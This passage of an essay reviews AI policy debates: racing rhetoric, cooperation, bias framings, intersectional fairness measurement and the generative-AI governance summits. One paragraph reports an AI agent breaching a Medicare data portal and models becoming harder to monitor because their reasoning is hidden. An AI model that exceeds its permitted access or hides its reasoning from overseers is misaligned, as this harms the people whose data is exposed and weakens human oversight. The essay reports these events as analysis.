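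Much of this applies to AI. A Spanish hospital that reads scans more accurately with an American model is better off, even though the profit goes abroad. But Krugman was writing about a country that exported only about a tenth of what it produced. If a few AI companies end up collecting a large share of the world's profits, a country's income will depend more on whether they are based there.

Other critics dispute Krugman's argument directly. *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness* argues that policymakers never understood competitiveness quite as Krugman assumed, and that its link with protectionism was weaker than he thought. ITIF (2011), a technology policy think tank in Washington, replied that refusing to believe in the race is "a sure sign that you're going to lose". It cited its own ranking, which placed the United States last among 40 countries and regions for improvement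 in innovation competitiveness over a decade. But a country that started near the top can do badly in a ranking of improvement, and the ranking doesn't show that Americans became poorer because others caught up.

The objection about social issues goes back to another economist, Richard Nelson, whose 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto* contrasted moon landings with poverty, much as Collingridge did. Ulnicane and colleagues use this contrast to warn that popular technologies attract money and attention at the expense of harder problems. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), Nelson asks the somewhat different question of why know-how improves so unevenly. Doctors can now prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill people, but methods of educating children have improved little. If teaching is harder to improve than medicine, moving money from AI to schools won't close the gap. Nelson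 also thinks that some social problems, such as global warming, badly need new technology.

Ulnicane's papers do not show that AI took money from social programmes. The European Commission planned to spend an average of €500 million a year on AI between 2018 and 2020. The money came from its research programme, so other researchers were the most likely to lose funding. The objection is more convincing when applied to political attention, which is also limited, though nobody in this debate has measured it.

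### The case for racing

Krugman made an exception for "rivalry for status and power", in which countries do compete. People who want their country to win the AI race argue mainly about power. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain both economic and military benefits. It also said America should win this race as it had won the space race. *Global, selective, or both* recounts that the US National Security Commission on AI had earlier argued that the country should not give up autonomous weapons alone while its enemies kept developing them.

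The objection to zero-sum thinking has little force when applied to military power, because only one country can have the strongest army, even though many can become richer together. A government that expects AI to decide military strength has reason to care who is ahead, even if its citizens would live just as well with their country in second place. The Strategist's *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance* criticises the American plan for bringing a zero-sum outlook to a technology that requires collaboration and ethical reflection. That may be true of AI in general, but it doesn't remove the military reason to compete.

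Krugman notes that fear of the Soviet Union in the 1950s led to funding for highways and science teaching, which were useful, but also for bomb shelters of doubtful value. His caution still applies, because talk of a race helps raise money but also makes it harder to question whether a particular project deserves it.

The objection that racing leads governments to regulate less has better evidence. In early November 2026, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). In his remark about guardrails, Trump made the acceptable amount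 of regulation depend on competition with China, which is the pressure Ulnicane described four years earlier.

It is harder to say how much of the policy this pressure explains. An administration that dislikes regulation in general might have opposed strict AI rules even without a foreign rival. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, so a country can regulate and still compete. Rivalry also doesn't push every government towards fewer rules. In 2018 the European Commission used global competition as an argument for a European legal framework. In the United States, rivalry has helped justify both weak rules for companies at home and strict limits on exporting advanced chips to China.

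### Cooperation between rivals

The strongest argument against racing starts from the premise that the race is real. *Global, selective, or both* describes a race to the bottom, in which countries neglect safety and human rights to help their companies thrive, and an arms race, in which one country's AI weapons give others an incentive to build them. Both are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The paper concludes that only global agreements can prevent an arms race, since a single country outside the agreement could restart it.

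Babic and Wong (2026) think that competition over AI is closer to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter will keep hunting the stag if they expect the others to, and will otherwise settle for a rabbit.

The choice between these games matters because each needs a different kind of agreement. In a stag hunt, countries mostly need confidence that the others will take part, and regular talks may provide it. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone is tempted to cheat, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. AI research on disease looks like a stag hunt, while AI weapons look like a prisoner's dilemma. Advanced chips fit neither well, since a chip in one country's data centre is no use to another.

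Verity Harding, the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, shares Ulnicane's dislike of zero-sum stories but recommends the space race as a model. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she calls the AI arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy" and says the space race shows how diplomacy can turn a dangerous rivalry into a system of rules. The best-known result of that diplomacy is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the moon.

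Ulnicane and Harding want similar policies but stress different parts of the same history, the space race and the Outer Space Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty two and a half years before the first moon landing, while both were still trying to get there first. Governments can evidently agree on limits without ending a race. This is encouraging for AI, and it suggests that race rhetoric does less harm to diplomacy than Ulnicane fears.

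An AI treaty would be harder to write, however. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* notes that the space race mainly affected telecommunications and aerospace, whereas AI could affect every part of the economy. No company's business in 1967 depended on putting warheads in orbit, but many companies now depend on AI systems that a treaty might restrict.

Some scholars think the focus on the two superpowers is a mistake. According to *AI Technologies and International Relations*, the idea of an arms race favours powerful states when people decide which actors matter. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that it also leads Western policymakers to overlook existing cooperation in forums whose members apply AI to shared problems without demanding identical rules. Turbov leads research at AIxGEO, the project that Harding directs, so the two opinions are not independent. The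 cooperation Turbov describes is also the easier kind, since countries lose little by working together on shared problems. It is therefore weak evidence that China and the United States would accept limits on systems that either considers necessary for its defence.

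## Who decides about AI, and who is left out?

Governments could settle these disputes about AI races and treaties without asking most of the people who live with AI. Ulnicane has written three papers on who takes part in decisions about the technology and who doesn't. They cover bias, the combined effects of race and gender, and generative AI, which produces text and images.

Ulnicane and Aini Aden's paper on bias appeared in 2023 in a special issue of *Review of Policy Research* on the politics and policy of AI. Ulnicane wrote the issue's introduction with the political scientist Tero Erkkilä. Other contributors examined the European Commission's stories about AI, library programmes for people who struggle with digital public services, and the neglect of existing power relations in AI policy.

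### Two explanations of bias

In *Power and politics in framing bias in Artificial Intelligence policy*, Ulnicane and Aden (2023) returned to the 49 policy documents from 2016 to 2018. A few of the documents never mentioned bias and several mentioned it only in passing, so Ulnicane and Aden concentrated on those that discussed it properly, though they didn't say how many there were. They examined how these documents described the causes of bias in AI, the harm it did and what should be done about it.

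They found two framings. In the technical one, people are prejudiced and AI can help. A 2017 review that two experts wrote for the British government suggested that AI could bring unconscious bias to the surface "more effectively than has been done in the past". On this view, if an AI system is itself biased, the fault lies in its data or design, and engineers can correct it with more representative data, better algorithms and trials before release.

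In the social framing, AI learns from a society that already treats groups unequally, then repeats that treatment in a form that looks objective. Better data only partly solves this problem. People who take this view also want a wider range of developers, a role for social scientists and affected groups, and a shift of power from companies to the public. Ulnicane and Aden favour this framing and call bias a "wicked" problem.

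Amazon, for example, trained a hiring tool on records of past employees, who were mostly men, and the tool marked down women. Under the technical framing, an engineer would remove details that reveal an applicant's sex, rebalance the data and check that equally qualified men and women get similar scores. The engineer might still expect the repaired tool to do better than human recruiters. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, wrote that well-designed systems could be fairer than people at screening job applications.

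Under the social framing, the company would first ask why it had hired so few women. If women were leaving because of harassment or low pay, a repaired tool would only send more of them into the same workplace. The company would also ask whether rejected applicants could challenge its decisions, and whether it should use such a tool at all. Amazon tried several times to repair the real tool and failed. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, later cited it as a system to abandon.

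Ulnicane and Aden call the technical framing powerful and suggest that it suits people who already have power. A technical fix is easy to offer, and it lets a company avoid discussing the political and economic roots of the problem. In 2017, the AI Now Institute had similarly warned of a "vested interest" in limiting the discussion to statistical bias, such as an unrepresentative sample. This is plausible, but policy documents can't reveal companies' motives, and Ulnicane and Aden say only that such interests "might" be at work. Engineers may also favour technical fixes simply because they can change a dataset but not the labour market.

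Ulnicane and Aden acknowledge that the framings are simplifications, and some documents contain both. The British review that expressed hope about AI exposing bias also criticised the AI workforce as unrepresentative of the population. The social framing also draws heavily on AI Now's annual reports, which had the fullest discussion of bias. The French data protection agency, the IEEE and the European Commission all referred to these reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a broad change of mind than it seems.

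Concrete examples of AI reducing bias were hard to find in the documents. Such cases may be difficult to detect, as Ulnicane and Aden concede, and are less likely to make the news than a tool that rejects women. Critics blamed biased AI on inequality in society, but hardly any of the documents suggested how to reduce that inequality.

### Four reports on gender and race

Many of the documents listed gender, race and age, but they hardly discussed how these interact. That is the subject of intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages such as those of race and gender combine and cannot be understood one at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term when arguing that American discrimination law failed to protect Black women. Ulnicane (2024), in *Intersectionality in Artificial Intelligence*, compared four reports that address the subject directly:

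- *Discriminating Systems* (AI Now Institute, 2019) reviewed research and figures on diversity, pay and harassment in the AI industry.
- *AI and Gender* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2019) came out of a workshop with 47 participants.
- *Artificial Intelligence and Gender Equality* (UNESCO, 2020) drew on a consultation with 17 experts.
- *Where Are the Women?* (Alan Turing Institute, 2021) used a new dataset of 19,535 careers in AI and data science.

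All four describe a vicious circle in which a workforce of mostly white, well-off men builds its assumptions into AI tools, which then disadvantage everyone else. AI Now reported that women made up 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google, and that 2.5 per cent of Google's workforce was Black. Earlier diversity programmes had not solved the problem. In the United States, women's share of computer science students fell from 37 per cent in 1984 to 18 per cent in 2015. The Turing researchers found that women in the field had more formal education than men but held fewer senior posts and were more likely to leave.

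These figures show that few women worked in AI, and cases like Amazon's show that some tools treat women badly. The link between the two is less certain. Amazon's tool learned its preference from old records, and a team of women could have trained it on the same records. A more varied team is probably more likely to notice the fault, but Ulnicane cites no comparison of tools built by different kinds of team.

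Besides hiring more women, the recommendations include equal pay, published figures on harassment, recruitment outside elite universities, and quotas for promotion. UNESCO wanted women to have real influence as well as greater numbers. AI Now wanted developers to assess whether some systems, such as software said to detect a person's sexuality from a photograph, should exist at all.

Ulnicane points out that the reports themselves leave people out. They come from a few elite institutions, and many of the experts they consulted were from Britain and the United States. People who label data or moderate content for AI companies, often in poorer countries, had no say in them. The reports also cite one another, and two of UNESCO's 17 experts had attended the workshop at the Leverhulme Centre, where Ulnicane now works. The agreement among the reports is therefore partly agreement within a small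 community.

Ulnicane discusses two ways that efforts at inclusion can fail. One is what the Turing report calls "participation washing", or treating people's mere presence in a project as proof of its legitimacy. For example, a company might show a finished hiring tool to a women's group, change nothing and then advertise the consultation. Ulnicane herself warns of the other, which is that a specialised report can make inequality look like a niche concern of women and minorities. This is partly why she and Aden studied general AI documents. But a general strategy may give inequality only a paragraph, so advocates of intersectionality probably need both kinds of document.

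### Can engineers measure fairness?

AI researchers have taken up the word "intersectionality" more readily than the idea. In *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) found 268 papers that mentioned the word at two conferences on AI and ethics. Judging mainly by titles and abstracts, they kept only 63 that took a broader approach, including topics such as power and social context. Most research in the field treats intersectionality as a statistical task, in which engineers divide people into smaller groups and try to equalise errors between them. Vethman and colleagues ask whether a Black woman who has faced racial profiling would care about more equal errors if she had little chance to contest them.

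They drew 206 recommendations from the 63 papers and grouped them into five themes: AI experts should work with other disciplines, reflect on their own position in society, share control with affected communities, examine who holds power, and question their data and metrics. The team discussed drafts with 27 people at a workshop hosted by a Dutch research institute. Participants found the advice valuable but expected their workplaces to limit how far they could question a project's goals. Some also feared they didn't know enough. The workshop provides useful evidence about obstacles, but it could not show whether the advice leads to fairer systems.

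There is still a strong case for measurement, and much of the best evidence for the social framing depends on it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and found that it performed worst on women with darker skin. Nobody could have seen this from a single accuracy figure. The same is true of hiring. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and a tool shortlists these numbers:

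| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| **Women** | 20 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 32 of 200 |
| **Total** | 40 of 200 | 32 of 200 | 72 of 400 |

American regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Women's rate of 16 per cent meets this test because it is exactly four-fifths of the men's 20 per cent. Black applicants' rate is also exactly four-fifths of white applicants' rate. But Black women have a rate of 12 per cent, only three-fifths of the rate for every other group. Comparing rates by race and sex together is a narrow, statistical version of intersectionality, but without it this employer would appear to comply.

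A numerical measure is also easier to enforce than a request to think about power. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, 2025) reports on interviews with 26 practitioners from 23 countries. Their fairness practices were inconsistent, and fairness often gave way to other priorities. Boufaied recommends that developers and other stakeholders agree on how to define and measure fairness.

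That agreement can't be purely technical, because reasonable measures of fairness conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, software used in American courts was more likely to label Black defendants than white ones as future criminals. The company that sold it replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true if the groups reoffend at different rates. For example, a tool might be used on two groups of 100 people, in which 50 and 20 people respectively will reoffend. If it identifies 80 per cent of the future offenders in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend, it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not have reoffended (20 per cent) and 4 of the 80 in the second (5 per cent).

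The tool is equally reliable for both groups by one measure, but its error rate for innocent people is four times as high in the first group. When reoffending rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can make all of these measures equal. Someone has to decide which errors matter most, and a computer scientist has no better claim to make that choice than a defendant or a judge.

### From technological fix to governance fix

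Ulnicane similarly objects to experts deciding how society should govern AI. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024), published online in July 2024 and in print in 2025, examines the first international initiatives on generative AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They are a set of OECD reports, the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park, and the Hiroshima process of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies.

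Japan began the Hiroshima process in May 2023, when it held the G7 presidency. By 30 October the G7 leaders had agreed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The OECD prepared a report for the process. The Bletchley summit followed on 1 and 2 November. According to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, it brought together 28 countries, including the United States and China, and more than 150 people from government, industry, academia and civil society. The British government prioritised "frontier AI" (the most capable general-purpose models) and the dangers of misuse and loss of control.

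Ulnicane describes this as "polycentric" governance, in which several overlapping centres make decisions and cooperate. But a few rich countries dominated it. Participants mostly argued about whether to prioritise immediate risks or a threat to humanity's existence, and paid little attention to what generative AI was for. In a summary of *Governance fix for generative AI?*, Ulnicane calls the technology a "supply-driven technology push with unclear public demand". In a school, for example, a discussion of risk would cover how to stop pupils cheating with a chatbot, while a discussion of purpose would start with whether the school needs one, and for what.

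The public was supposed to adapt to the technology and help reduce its risks, but not to influence its direction. Ulnicane calls this the "paradox of generative AI governance", because a very large public uses the technology while a small group of technical experts governs it.

Ulnicane's term "governance fix" applies the idea of a technological fix to rule-making. Believers in technological fixes think that engineers are best placed to solve a social problem and that a good device makes political argument unnecessary. In a governance fix, experts on AI risk replace the engineers, and a code or set of principles, which they can write quickly and without public debate about goals, replaces the device. Both kinds of fix allow companies to promote solutions that suit them and politicians to avoid harder choices. Ulnicane recommends Responsible Innovation instead, and wants governments to counter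 the power of large technology companies by enabling broad public participation.

Much of the record from 2023 fits her description. OECD's *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023) describes a meeting held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what people said but not who said it. The rule encourages frankness but prevents outsiders from seeing which interests supported which proposal. Before the Bletchley summit, civil society groups complained in an open letter to the British prime minister that the summit left out the communities and workers most affected by AI. A separate programme of public events, the AI Fringe, took place alongside it.

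Other parts fit less well. In one of the Hiroshima principles, the G7 asks companies to prioritize AI that addresses "the world's greatest challenges", including climate, health and education. The G7 therefore did address the purpose of AI, although it left companies to decide how to pursue it. The process also continued after the first rules were written. OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates the framework under which companies report on their practices to February 2025, 21 months after the process began. "Governance fix" describes how experts and officials produced the first rules better than it describes what followed.

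### Do severe risks need experts to act fast?

The best defence of the 2023 initiatives is that some risks are too technical and too urgent for a long public debate. Specialists, not a citizens' assembly, have to test whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, and they may have to keep the details from attackers. The G7 also moved quickly, producing its code in about five months, whereas the EU's AI Act took almost three years from proposal to parliamentary approval.

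Events in 2026 strengthened this defence, because it takes experts to find out what the models involved can do. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In December the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

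Deciding what to do about the results is a different task. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only in September, so a company's own experts had known about a public matter long before elected politicians did. Experts can estimate how likely an accident is, but how much risk to accept depends partly on what people get in return. A danger worth accepting for a new cancer treatment may not be justified for better advertising. Ulnicane is right that risk can't be settled without discussing purpose, though her article gives little guidance for cases when there isn't time for that discussion.

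One answer is to let experts act first and give the public a way to challenge them afterwards. For example, a regulator could suspend a dangerous model on expert advice but be required to justify the decision later at a public hearing. This would keep decisions fast, but it would work only if the public got enough information to challenge them. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* makes a related argument that public contestability is crucial if companies are to use AI in the public interest.

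Talk of severe risk can also make governments do more. Cheung (2025) found in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that Britain changed its approach to AI in response to a sense of crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. In March 2023 the government had proposed a "pro-innovation" approach that relied on existing regulators. By November it had hosted the Bletchley summit and announced an institute to test advanced models. More capable models appeared in the same months, so the effect of the framing is hard to separate from that of the technology.

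Ulnicane and Cheung agree that framing matters. Ulnicane shows what was left out of the discussion under the risk frame, while Cheung shows that this frame led a government to act. Cheung also treats the ability to set the agenda as a form of power in its own right. This supports Ulnicane's concern about who took part in the discussion, because the people who define an emergency also influence which responses seem reasonable.

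### The later summits

Governments paid more attention to the purpose of AI after the Bletchley summit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they added innovation and inclusion to safety as stated goals, although the best-known result was still about risk. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. The Paris summit of February 2025 dropped "safety" from its name and ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. India organised its summit in February 2026 around people, planet and progress.

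Participation changed less. Thousands of people took part in an online consultation before the Paris summit, but governments negotiated the final statement. Such a consultation meets Ulnicane's standard only if participants can change the result. Otherwise it comes close to participation washing, no matter how many people reply.

The risk frame also lost ground sooner than her article might suggest. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, report that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from the G7 summit in Canada in June 2025, and see this as part of a wider shift. Less attention to risk did not automatically mean more attention to social purpose, since a month later the American government published its plan to win the AI race.

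More countries now take part in AI governance, but the public's role has grown less. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* describes a Friends Group for the Hiroshima process, launched in May 2024 with the support of 49 countries and regions, most of which belonged to the OECD. The United Nations offers a broader forum, and in August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary report. This gives poorer countries a better chance to be heard. Less has changed for the public, because experts still write the assessment and governments still lead the discussion.
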